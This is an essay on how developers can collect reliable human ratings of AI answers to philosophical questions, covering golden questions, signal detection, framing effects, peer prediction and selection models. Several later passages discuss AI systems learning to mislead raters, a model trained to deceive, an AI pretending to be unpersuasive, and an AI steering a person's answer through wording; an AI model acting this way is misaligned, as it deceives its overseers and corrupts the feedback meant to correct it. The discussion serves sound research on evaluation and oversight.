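The form should end with an unscored question about whether the rater agrees with the conclusion. This lets raters record disagreement there instead of in the reasoning criteria. It also lets the developer compare Answer B's scores from raters who accept its conclusion with those from raters who reject it. Suppose 80% of those who accept it mark the third criterion "Yes", against 30% of those who reject it. Some raters may have accepted the conclusion because the argument convinced them, so the 50-point gap may not all be bias. Asking a separate group for their opinion on the question before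 they read either answer would rule out that explanation, but it might also make them more determined to defend that opinion.

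## Tasks with known answers

When two raters apply the same rubric to the same answer and disagree about whether its conclusion follows, their scores don't show which of them misread the argument. To check each rater's reliability, a developer can mix known-answer tasks, also called golden questions, in with the ordinary items.

For example, a rater might compare 50 pairs of answers in a session, and in five of those pairs one answer contains a planted fallacy. The rater may know that some pairs are checks, but not which ones. The developer can use the results to screen out raters who miss too many fallacies, or to weight or correct a rater's other ratings. The checks can also train raters if the developer reveals the correct rating after each one. Raters will remember the pairs they got feedback on, so training and screening need separate sets.

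### A test of golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, paid 90 people to choose the safer of two AI answers. Each person judged nine pairs, including two golden questions, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the other pairs. For the other 45, the golden questions contained an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

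With the disguised questions, people who got both right chose the expected answer on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who missed at least one. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was about four points larger with the disguised questions, but with so few people, that difference could be chance. Even the larger gap is less than one of the seven answers, so two golden questions give little information about an individual rater.

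Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, with near-certain answers and the same format as the other questions. They propose letting a reward model pick the pairs it is most confident about, and experts can then remove unsuitable ones. This is risky for philosophical answers, because a reward model that has learned to favor length may be most confident when one answer is much longer. Raters who share that bias would then do better on the golden questions.

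Pay can also weaken the checks. In a mathematical model of raters who want the bonus but dislike effort, Liu and colleagues show that adding golden questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. With more questions, a careful rater is almost certain to pass, so they can put in less effort until the risk of failing starts to matter.

### Known answers in philosophy

Some parts of philosophical work have established answers even when the main question does not:

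| Item | Known answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An argument with a planted fallacy | The conclusion does not follow | Planted errors may be cruder than real ones |
| A valid argument for an unwelcome conclusion | The conclusion follows | Says nothing about judging premises |
| Two equivalent wordings | Both get the same score | Someone who scores everything the same passes |
| A claim settled by proof | True or false, as proved | Specialists may remember the result |
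| A question with an empirical answer | The recorded result | A good argument can predict the wrong result |

An answer with a planted fallacy can have two premises: if a life contains more good than bad, creating it makes the world better, and creating a certain person made the world better. Its conclusion is that this person's life contained more good than bad. That doesn't follow, because the person might have had a miserable life and discovered a vaccine. A matching item of the same length can run the argument in the valid direction. The developer should plant fallacies in arguments for both sides, or raters who dislike one conclusion will score well just by rejecting it.

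The developer could use this argument, which has an unwelcome conclusion: a world with more total happiness is always better, and a vast population of barely happy people can have more total happiness than a small population of very happy people, so the vast population can be better. Many people find the conclusion hard to accept, but it follows from the premises.

Some answers are known because they have been proved. Arrow's theorem, for example, proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a certain short list of reasonable-sounding conditions, so an AI answer that presents a method as meeting them all is wrong. The theorem doesn't settle which condition to give up, so that question can't be used as a task with a known answer.

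An empirical item could ask raters to compare two arguments about the result of an experiment, such as one testing whether philosophers resist framing effects better than other academics. The raters must not know the result, and the developer needs many such items because even a careful reasoner can be wrong about a single result.

Developers also use expert agreement as the known answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which specialists, such as tenured scholars, label AI answers according to written standards and a senior expert settles disagreements. If specialists keep disagreeing, the developers revise the standard, since it may be ambiguous. Revision makes sense for a criterion like "states its premises". But when specialists disagree about population ethics itself, clearer wording won't help, and a senior expert's ruling would make one side's view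 the "correct" rating.

### Separating skill from leniency

Suppose a rater accepts 80% of the sound arguments in a set of golden questions and 30% of the unsound ones, which contain a planted flaw. If half the arguments are sound, the rater is right 75% of the time. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, divides this performance into sensitivity (the ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones) and response bias (the general tendency to accept or reject).

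In the theory's simplest version, a rater's impression of how sound an argument is is a single number. Impressions of unsound arguments follow a bell curve, and impressions of sound arguments follow a second bell curve of the same width, centered higher. The rater accepts an argument when their impression of it is above a personal cutoff.

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.30) = −0.524. Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves:

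d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37.

Response bias is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centers:

c = −½ [z(0.80) + z(0.30)] = −½ (0.842 − 0.524) ≈ −0.16.

A sensitivity of 0 means that the rater accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often. At 1.37, the rater's judgments are informative but far from reliable. The bias is slightly negative, so the rater is a little too willing to accept. Moving the cutoff to the midpoint would raise accuracy only from 75% to 75.3%, so telling this rater to be stricter would barely help. Better training or clearer material might help more.

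A second rater who accepts 95% of sound arguments and 61% of unsound ones has the same sensitivity, but a bias of −0.96 and an accuracy of only 67%. The developer should keep this rater, because the problem is a lenient cutoff, which the developer can correct for. In an evenly split set, an argument has a 61% chance of being sound if the second rater accepts it and only an 11% chance if this rater rejects it. For the first rater, the figures are 73% and 22%. The developer should therefore give the second rater's rejections more weight than the first rater's, and the second rater's acceptances less.

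The developer can also correct a rater's overall acceptance rate. If the first rater accepts 70% of an AI's arguments, the estimated share that is sound is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 80%. The correction doesn't show which arguments the rater misjudged.

All of these corrections need many golden questions. With 20 sound and 20 unsound arguments, the 95% confidence interval for the first rater's sensitivity runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, and the bias can't be distinguished from zero. If one item in ten is a golden question, a rater has to complete 400 ratings to provide those 40 judgments.

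For the 1983 syllogism experiment on belief bias, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 0.67 and a bias of −0.89 when people believed the conclusion, and a sensitivity of 1.43 and a bias of +0.57 when they disbelieved it. Belief apparently made people more lenient and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, although these are group averages and the result depends on the two curves having the same width. A developer should calculate both measures separately for conclusions the rater believes and those the rater disbelieves.

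### Framing and claims of known truth

When a rater changes a score after a rewording, it is usually unclear which score was better. Using claims already known to be true or false solves this problem. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built FrameRef, a dataset based on factual claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia. A language model reworded each claim in five ways: by attributing it to an authority, saying that most people accept it, making it emotional, making it sensational or associating it with prestige. A second model removed rewordings that changed the main claim.

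The researchers then had 120 people judge 20 claims each without looking anything up. Half of the 2,400 judgments were about true claims. The test used 40 claims, each in six versions (the original and five rewordings), and nobody saw two versions of the same claim.

People accepted 70.4% of the true claims and 55.0% of the false ones. That corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.41 and a bias of about −0.33, so they could barely tell true from false and leaned towards accepting. The share of false claims they accepted varied with the wording (χ² = 11.80, p = 0.038). For true claims, any effect of wording was too small to detect reliably (χ² = 6.88, p = 0.23).

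This evidence is modest because the researchers did not test whether the effect was larger for false claims than for true ones, and with only 20 false claims, a few unusual rewordings could have produced the result. But the pattern resembles the one in the experiment on author labels, where the labels mainly affected the scores of fallacious comments.

Familiarity with a topic made people more confident, but not better at rejecting false claims. People who said they knew little about a claim's topic were 10.3 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones, and this gap grew to 52.8 points among those who said they knew a lot. De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing effects emerged at high familiarity, because people then accepted significantly more than half of the false claims under several rewordings. However, these people also accepted 66% of the false claims in their original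 wording, so comparing acceptance with 50% doesn't isolate the effect of framing.

### Training raters with feedback

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. People who learned the correct answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. Only the group given feedback after each pair improved as the experiment went on.

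Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and at the highest level of confidence they did worse than chance. Feedback largely fixed this. It also seems to have made them rely less on a misleading cue. People tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when that assumption was true than when it was false, compared with 3.4 times higher with feedback. The experiment is encouraging for developers who want to train raters to ignore polish, although identifying an author is a different task from judging an argument.

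Training can also make raters stricter without making them better at the task. In the online game Bad News, players learn about misinformation techniques by spreading misinformation themselves. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports two large experiments in which players became better at telling manipulative from non-manipulative content, mainly because they trusted the manipulative content less. But in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) replicated an earlier study four times using more true posts, and found that the game reduced belief in true posts as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones.

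*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists re-analyses that separate sensitivity from response bias. In the two large experiments, sensitivity rose by only 0.02 to 0.13 standard deviations. One study of 1,002 people in India had found a gain of 0.45, but everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Sensitivity, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, so easier headlines may not fully explain the earlier gain. Each test also had only two true headlines and six false ones.

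In another study, of 2,558 people, adding feedback exercises to the game produced a gain of only 0.06 standard deviations, a much less encouraging result than the Czech experiment's. One possible reason is that the game teaches general warning signs, such as polarizing language, that also appear in reputable newspapers. A course that teaches raters to distrust the word "clearly" could have the same weakness.

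A developer who trains raters on planted fallacies should include just as many sound arguments. Otherwise, raters who have only learned to reject more arguments will appear to have improved. The developer should also test how well raters tell fallacious arguments from sound ones before and after training. Half the raters should take the two test sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

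On open-ended questions, the trainer also has to allow disagreement. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), 26 medical students rated AI answers to patients' questions. A physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected obvious mistakes but kept legitimate differences of opinion. The same approach would suit philosophers, although someone would have to decide which differences are legitimate.

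### Does the skill transfer?

Liu and colleagues found that golden questions predicted raters' performance on other questions with fairly clear answers. Their experiment did not test whether golden questions also predict performance on questions without clear answers, which a developer needs them to do for philosophy.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1986 study in which undergraduates took a 40-hour lecture course in formal logic and got no better at the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check an if–then rule. Training that doesn't help with a logic puzzle may not help raters compare two essays either. Knowing about a bias also doesn't appear to be enough to resist it. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own 2015 experiment, 62% of the philosophers said they were already familiar with framing effects and 13% claimed expertise in them, but neither group was less susceptible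 to them.

Philosophers as a group do well on other tests, including tests of evaluating arguments. So skill on golden questions, which have known answers, more plausibly transfers to some parts of a rating than to others. Noticing that an answer has confused "if" with "only if" takes the same skill whether or not anyone knows the answer to the underlying question. Deciding whether the interests of possible people matter takes something else, which no golden question measures. A developer could reasonably use golden questions to weight a rater's scores on an argument's validity, but has much less reason to use them to weight the rater's overall preference between two answers.

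Even if skill on golden questions is related to skill on open ones, raters' weights should be set cautiously. If the correlation were 0.3, a rater one standard deviation above average on golden questions would be expected to be only 0.3 standard deviations above average on open ones. Doubling that rater's weight would probably be too much.

Developers can test whether raters who do well on golden questions also resist order effects on open ones. They can group raters by how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones on golden questions, show them pairs of answers to open questions in both orders, several weeks apart, and compare how often raters in each group change their choice. If the best raters change theirs as often as the worst, golden questions are a poor guide to resistance to order effects. If they change less often, that is evidence that they are more consistent, though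 they may still be wrong. Developers can also collect ratings on a disputed question that an experiment or proof is likely to settle soon, and score them afterwards, though such questions are rare in ethics.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

Some scoring rules are designed to reward good answers when nobody knows the correct one. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, each rater gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Raters earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The rule assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers Answer B will then expect B to be more popular than supporters of Answer A expect, and so expects to score highest by honestly choosing B. The rule also assumes a large group whose members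 would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

A related method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer. If 60% of raters choose Answer A but raters predicted on average that 75% would, then Answer B got 40% instead of the predicted 25%, so the method selects B. This can work for factual questions with a tempting wrong answer, because people who know the truth often know that others will get it wrong. On the question about the extra happy person, Answer B might win only because its supporters think of themselves as a small minority.

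In peer prediction, a rater earns points when their answer helps predict another rater's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the score

log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer).

If learning one rater's choice raises the predicted chance of another rater's actual choice from 50% to 60%, the first rater earns log(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.18. A rater who chooses at random earns nothing on average.

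Qiu and colleagues trained a language model to deceive, then restored most of its lost accuracy by retraining it with peer prediction scores from a model about sixty times smaller. The questions covered 85 fields, including philosophy, but all had checkable answers, which the researchers withheld from the scoring. The mathematical guarantee of honesty holds only if everyone starts from the same expectations or the pool is large and diverse, and it doesn't cover collusion. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is only one of several stable strategies under the original peer prediction method, and that raters may earn just as much if they all give uninformative answers.

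These rules are designed to make people report what they really think, but a rater's honest opinion can still be biased. If most raters sincerely prefer the longer of two answers, each rater's choice helps predict the others', so peer prediction rewards them for choosing the longer one.

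## What can be recovered when nobody knows the answer

A scoring rule can reward raters for being sincere, and known-answer tasks can show which raters are careful, but a developer can't use either to learn whether it would be better to create the extra happy person. For such a question, how much the five countermeasures can recover depends on the source of the rating errors. Even without an answer key, a developer can detect errors that change when the protocol changes, but errors that every rater shares stay hidden. Other errors appear only after a developer trains an AI to win the raters' approval. No experiment can compare the ratings with the truth here, so most of the evidence is argument.

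### Errors that change with the protocol

If one of two answers is better and a rater picks Answer A in one order and Answer B in the other, exactly one of those verdicts is wrong. Counting these reversals therefore gives a minimum error rate. If a rater judges 100 such pairs in both orders and changes the winner in 30 of them, at least 30 of the 200 verdicts, or 15%, are wrong. The same calculation works for two wordings with the same meaning, or for two author labels on the same text.

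There is no similar maximum. A rater who never changes a verdict could be right about all 100 pairs or wrong about all of them. Correcting for order and wording can at best recover the verdict that the rater would have given on the arguments alone. If those verdicts would be right 60% of the time, a flawless protocol gets the rater to 60% accuracy.

Disagreement between raters also sets a minimum on the share who are wrong. If 60% of raters stably prefer Answer A and 40% stably prefer Answer B, at least 40% are wrong, provided the question has a right answer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, applies this reasoning to philosophy as a whole in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Dai argues that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much people disagree.

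### Errors that every rater shares

Raters from a society in which everyone accepts slavery might prefer an essay that defends it to one that condemns it, in both orders, under every wording and with the authors' names hidden. They may also do well on known-answer tasks, because they can spot an invalid step as well as anyone. Comparing their ratings won't reveal their mistake, because it lies in a premise that none of them questions.

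Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that an AI that shares our preferences might as easily bring about a catastrophe as avert one, given how badly people have gone wrong about morality in the past. Evolutionary debunking is the argument that natural selection shaped our moral intuitions to help our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those intuitions were true. If that is right, all human raters may have some of the same distortions, and a larger panel would only measure them more precisely.

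One candidate is our poor grasp of large numbers. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualize it. The standard objection to Answer A's principle involves a vast population of barely happy people. If nobody can imagine a hundred billion lives, all raters may undervalue that population and find the objection stronger than it is, whichever answer comes first.

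A developer can expose some shared errors by recruiting raters who don't share them. If the panel on slavery had included enslaved people, the raters would have disagreed. But recruiting can't expose errors that everyone alive today shares. Dai also suspects that people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take, and gives the split between the analytic and continental traditions as an example. That would be an order effect produced by a whole education, and nobody can test for it by educating the same rater twice in opposite orders.

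### Errors that training creates

Raters' weaknesses do limited damage when nobody has written the answers to exploit them. They do more damage when a developer trains an AI on approval, because the training rewards anything that raises approval. A simple model shows how much correctness can be lost.

Suppose each answer's approval is the sum of its correctness and its appeal. Appeal covers everything that makes raters like an answer without making it more correct. Correctness and appeal are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for correctness and 2 for appeal. As a stand-in for training, the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval.

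The standard deviation of approval is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's approval is about 5.6. Correctness accounts for one-fifth of the variance in approval, and on average it also accounts for one-fifth of the winner's lead:

expected gain in correctness = 2.51 × 1² / √(1² + 2²) ≈ 1.12.

The other 4.5 points are appeal. Reducing the spread of appeal changes the result as follows:

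| Standard deviation of appeal | Expected gain in correctness | Expected gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |

Halving appeal therefore raises the gain in correctness by 58%. Generating 10,000 answers instead of 100, without changing appeal, raises the gain only to 1.72. In this model, a protocol that halves appeal improves correctness slightly more than generating a hundred times as many answers.

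Random rating errors with a standard deviation of 2 would do as much damage as appeal, but a developer could halve them by averaging four independent ratings of each answer. Averaging wouldn't reduce the effect of appeal, because the raters share it. Blinding, style controls and rubrics might reduce it. Nobody has measured how widely correctness and appeal vary among philosophical answers, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what a real protocol would achieve.

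### Where the model is too kind

Selecting for approval always helps a little in this model, even when appeal is very strong, partly because the model assumes that correctness and appeal are independent. If the truth about a question is unwelcome or hard to explain, correct answers tend to have less appeal. With a correlation of −0.5, the expected gain in correctness falls from 1.12 to exactly zero. With a stronger negative correlation, the winning answer is on average less correct than one picked at random. Halving appeal matters even more when the correlation is negative. At −0.5, it raises the gain from zero to 1.25.

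The bell curve is another generous assumption, because it makes extreme appeal very rare. Suppose instead that one answer in 50 contains a trick that adds 20 points of approval, such as an argument so intricate that raters assume it is right. A batch of 100 answers then has an 87% chance of containing at least one such answer, which is nearly always chosen. The expected gain in correctness falls from 1.12 to about 0.36. Choosing from only 10 answers would give a larger expected gain, 0.57, because most batches of 10 don't contain the trick.

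Training on ratings, unlike picking from a fixed batch, changes the answers an AI gives. An AI that earns a reward for a trick in 2% of its answers will use the trick more often and may find others. A protocol that worked well on earlier answers may therefore fail once the AI has trained on the ratings. A developer should repeat the label-swap experiments and the tests with planted fallacies after each round of training, using the newly trained AI's answers.

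### Should approval train an AI or only test it?

Dai proposes to keep human approval out of the training. The developer would train the AI in a way that doesn't aim directly at plausibility, and would need an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy. People would then use their sense of what is plausible only to detect errors.

Invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose half of an AI's answers are correct, and people find 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones plausible. A plausible answer then has a 73% chance of being correct. Now suppose the developer trains the AI to give plausible answers, and people now find 95% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones plausible. If half of the answers are still correct, a plausible answer has only a 51% chance of being correct. The raters' approval is then almost no evidence that an answer is correct,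 even though the raters are no worse than before.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that if AI becomes extremely persuasive without being reliably truthful, finding an AI-written argument convincing will no longer give any reader a good reason to believe its conclusion. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. It removes the support that the argument seemed to give, without showing that the conclusion is false.

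Dai's comment under Carlsmith's essay adds that human evaluations don't seem safe against superhuman optimization. The persuasion experiments give this some support, because participants were very poor at noticing an AI's false claims even though the AI had no superhuman understanding of them.

Dai's proposal requires another training signal, which is hard to find. An AI that imitates human philosophers learns from books and articles that people found plausible enough to publish. Rewarding an AI for consistency relies on someone judging which claims are plausibly consistent. Dai would like researchers to first work out what philosophical reasoning is and why it works, a subject called metaphilosophy. Failing that, Dai considers some indirect methods better than training directly on plausibility. This seems right as a matter of degree, because an AI that learns from old books has had no chance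 to learn what sways today's raters.

A test can also become training by accident. If a developer builds 100 versions of an AI and releases the one whose answers people find most plausible, the selection model applies to versions as it did to answers. The developer should set a pass mark in advance and limit the number of attempts.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy to the hands that early image generators drew, often with four or six fingers. Anyone can recognize a bad hand, so developers got quick feedback and could always take more photographs. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognize. Dai also worries that people might start to trust AI philosophy after an improvement that was only apparent. Among other things, Dai suggests training a copy of a model purely to persuade, then subtracting the resulting changes from the original model's parameters.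 The aim is to weaken persuasion techniques that aren't valid reasoning. But good reasons persuade people too, so the subtraction might also remove some of the model's ability to give them.

### Penalizing approval of proven mistakes

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that training AI to be better at philosophy might make it better at persuading people of incorrect positions. In a later post, the same author argues that the obvious training method, having professional philosophers grade the AI's arguments, rewards whatever sounds persuasive to philosophers. Since proofs settle only some questions, the author looked for a way to make an AI good at being correct but bad at persuading people of falsehoods.

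One proposal, still a sketch, uses questions with provable answers. People rate the AI's arguments as usual, but their approval counts against the AI when the argument is provably wrong. For example, the AI might claim that a voting method meets all of Arrow's conditions, which Arrow's theorem shows is impossible. If a rater finds the answer convincing, the AI loses reward. Under the selection model, appealing to raters would then be a disadvantage on those questions.

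The hope is that the AI would become worse at arguing for false conclusions in general, even on questions without proofs. There is some precedent, because language models tuned to behave badly in one narrow respect can start to behave badly in many others. But an AI could instead learn to recognize provable questions and avoid misleading people only on those. The author expects the scheme to fail, partly because an AI might pretend to be unpersuasive, and doubts it would reduce risk on balance.

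More modestly, a developer could use the same data to track how often raters approve of provably wrong answers from one round of training to the next. If the rate rises from 20% to 35%, the AI has probably become better at misleading raters, and the developer has less reason to trust ratings of its answers to open questions too. A steady rate would be weaker evidence, since the AI might behave differently when no proof exists.

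### Expert evaluation with more help

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts much of this diagnosis. Other kinds of research that are hard to check can at least use evidence from similar cases. For example, nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 yet, but researchers can grade the forecaster's shorter-term or older forecasts. Ethics has no feedback of this kind. People can observe where a consensus forms, but that doesn't settle whether the consensus is right.

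Carlsmith is still optimistic that developers can make progress. They can train AI on excellent human philosophy, especially examples of someone applying a principle to a new case. They can use the best human evaluators, on the assumption that people can recognize good reasoning they couldn't have produced. Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge well alone, might eventually make evaluation better than any expert's.

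In the extra happy person example, an AI assistant could point out the premise missing from Answer B, and a rater who had missed the gap could confirm it in a minute. But the assistant would then decide which gaps the rater sees. If it lists four problems with Answer B and one with Answer A, it introduces a bias that neither counterbalancing nor blinding would remove. Giving each answer its own critic, with the same space for criticism, would reduce this risk, though the more skilled critic could still sway the rater. Dai finds the public results of scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expects philosophy to be particularly difficult for it.

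Transparency tools could reveal how an AI arrived at its answer, which ratings can't. Two AIs might write the same answer word for word, one because it followed the argument and the other because it predicted what the raters would like. Any protocol based only on the text must score both answers the same. With transparency tools, researchers could distrust the second AI even when its answer seemed excellent. But an AI can reason openly and sincerely from a false premise, and then the tools would not reveal the error.

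Carlsmith also questions how much pressure human judgment has to withstand. An AI's concepts need to hold up only against the degree of optimization the AI applies, and an AI that respects honesty will meet fewer strange cases than one that tries to maximize it. The rare trick example supports this, since choosing from 10 answers worked better than choosing from 100. In the original model, however, gentler selection reduces correctness and appeal by the same proportion, so it is no substitute for reducing appeal.

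Carlsmith thinks that many philosophical mistakes can be corrected, and that the most dangerous are those that put civilization permanently on the wrong path. A developer who keeps the original ratings and wordings can at least retrain an AI after discovering a mistake in the protocol.

### When the AI chooses the wording

In one of Carlsmith's examples, framing effects are a more serious problem than error in a dataset. Suppose a very capable AI is unsure whether some way of influencing a person counts as manipulation. It would be natural to ask the person, but the AI may be able to foresee that one way of presenting the question will get a yes and another will get a no. The AI's choice of presentation then decides the answer in the person's place, even if the AI has no wish to influence anyone, because it has to present the question somehow.

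The same could happen with the question about the extra happy person. In the invented figures for the two wordings, 60% of raters favored Answer A when asked whether creating the person is better, but 48% did when asked whether failing to create them is bad, so the wording determines whether Answer A gets a majority.

A developer can take that choice away from the AI by having people write the wordings in advance, randomly assigning who sees which, and having the AI report the result for each. This removes the simplest kind of control, but the AI may still choose when to ask and which background facts to mention. Wordings written in advance also don't help with a question that comes up in the middle of the AI's work. Carlsmith expects that some questions will be too complicated to explain to a person, and that the AI sometimes won't be able to wait for a reply.

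When there is time, the AI could tell the person that it predicts they would probably agree under one wording and disagree under the other. This gives them the same information as a swap test, and they can then look for the cause of the difference. The wording of the disclosure could also sway them, but someone who knows that their answer depends on the presentation can resist its influence better than someone who sees only one version. If they are still undecided after comparing both wordings, the AI should record that they have no settled view instead of treating their latest answer as permission.

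### Skill from checkable fields

Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection never favored our ancestors for being right about puzzles in decision theory, but it produced a general ability to reason that seems to have led to some philosophical knowledge. Training an AI to reason well about other things might have the same side effect.

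The post's most promising plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several highly capable AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The developers would then test them all on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

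The plan never trains an AI on approval of its philosophy, so it largely avoids the errors that such training creates. The plan might also correct some errors that all people share. For example, an AI that learned to handle large numbers properly in forecasting might also take scale into account when it considered a vast population.

A reader on Forethought's site objected that fields with and without checkable answers may need different kinds of reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog had already raised this possibility and agreed to add philosophical cases in which people are confident of the right view. The reader replied that we should also ask whether the AIs' basic methods are plausible in themselves. Both additions reintroduce human judgment, along with any errors people share.

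Starting points are a harder problem. Suppose two AIs are equally good at mathematics and forecasting, but one finds it obvious that a world with more good in it is better, and the other finds it obvious that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. No result in mathematics or forecasting favors either principle, so the contest can't show which is right. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more coherent, in which case an AI with wrong starting points would still be wrong. The contest can still eliminate AIs that reason badly from either principle. Transfer is most plausible for this part of the task, as it was for human raters.

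A second plan in the post is a ladder of evaluators. Philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on agreement, until the AIs are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognize philosophy that is better than its own. Another reader doubted that recognizing good philosophy is easier than doing it. Recognition is easier in some fields, since someone can check a proof that would have taken them years to find. But in chess, confirming that a move is the best can take as much searching as finding it. Philosophy may contain problems of both kinds. The ladder also starts with human approval, so if the first philosophers reward answers for being appealing, later generations may inherit that preference and refine it.

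Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting answers that different methods agree on. Agreement is good evidence when the methods have different weaknesses, but much weaker evidence when all the AIs learned from the same human writing, because they may then share the same errors. Nine automated judges with correlated errors, for example, provided only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Developers could use Shulman's contest to compare feedback protocols as well as AIs. They could collect ratings of arguments on questions with known answers, using a single wording in one protocol, several wordings in another and a rubric in a third. The protocol that most often identified the correct answer would be the best candidate for open questions. The test should use answers from an AI trained to persuade, because a protocol that works on ordinary answers may not work on answers designed to win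 raters over.

### What a stable answer is worth

Whether the countermeasures bring ratings closer to the truth also depends on what moral truth is, which is a question in metaethics. Three common views give different answers:

| View | What a stable verdict indicates | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth is what people would endorse on reflection | The verdict has passed part of the test for being true | The rest of the reflection |
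| Moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks | Order and wording did not decide the verdict | A reason to think the raters' judgment tracks the truth |
| Moral claims express attitudes and don't state facts | The rater has a settled attitude | A way to choose between people with different attitudes |

On the reflection view, a person who would reverse their verdict after a change of wording hasn't yet reached a view they would endorse on reflection, so removing order and framing effects brings the ratings closer to the target. Bentham's Bulldog points out that moral truth would also be easier for an AI to discover if this view were correct, because researchers can check, at least in principle, what people would care about under specified conditions.

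If moral truth is independent of us, stability is only a weak sign that a verdict is right. Suppose raters' verdicts are stable 70% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. If a verdict starts with a 50% chance of being right, learning that it is stable raises that chance to 54%. The panel that accepted slavery, for example, gave perfectly stable verdicts. Instability would still be a useful warning, but a developer who removed all of it might be no closer to the truth.

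On the third view, which philosophers call noncognitivism, a rating of a moral conclusion can't be wrong the way a forecast can. A framing effect then shows that the rater's attitude is unsettled or that the two wordings evoke different attitudes. Carlsmith raises the similar possibility that philosophy has no single correct way to extend our concepts to new cases, only ways that particular people would endorse, which could differ from person to person. Dai sees no attractive option for an AI, which would have to impose one philosophical tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or compromise between the two.

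Dai warns that building an AI on the wrong metaethical theory could be disastrous. If moral truth is independent of us, an AI should look for it instead of adopting human values, but that design would be a terrible mistake if no such truth exists. An AI whose designers assumed that people can't be wrong about their values wouldn't help people avoid moral errors. Dai suspects that many researchers make one of these assumptions without noticing. A developer can build one into a feedback protocol in the same way, for example by treating the average over all wordings as the correct answer. The developer can't check the assumption because, as Bentham's Bulldog notes, nobody can verify whether moral facts depend on our attitudes.

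The reflection view at least suggests an experiment. A developer could give a small group several weeks to study the question about the extra happy person, with the best arguments on both sides, time for discussion and several wordings. Their final verdicts would be a rough estimate of what people endorse on reflection, and the developer could see which of the cheaper protocols predicts them best. Half the group would study the case for Answer A first, and half the case for Answer B. If enough people took part and the two halves still reached different conclusions, there might be no single answer that people would endorse on reflection, and so nothing for a better protocol to recover.
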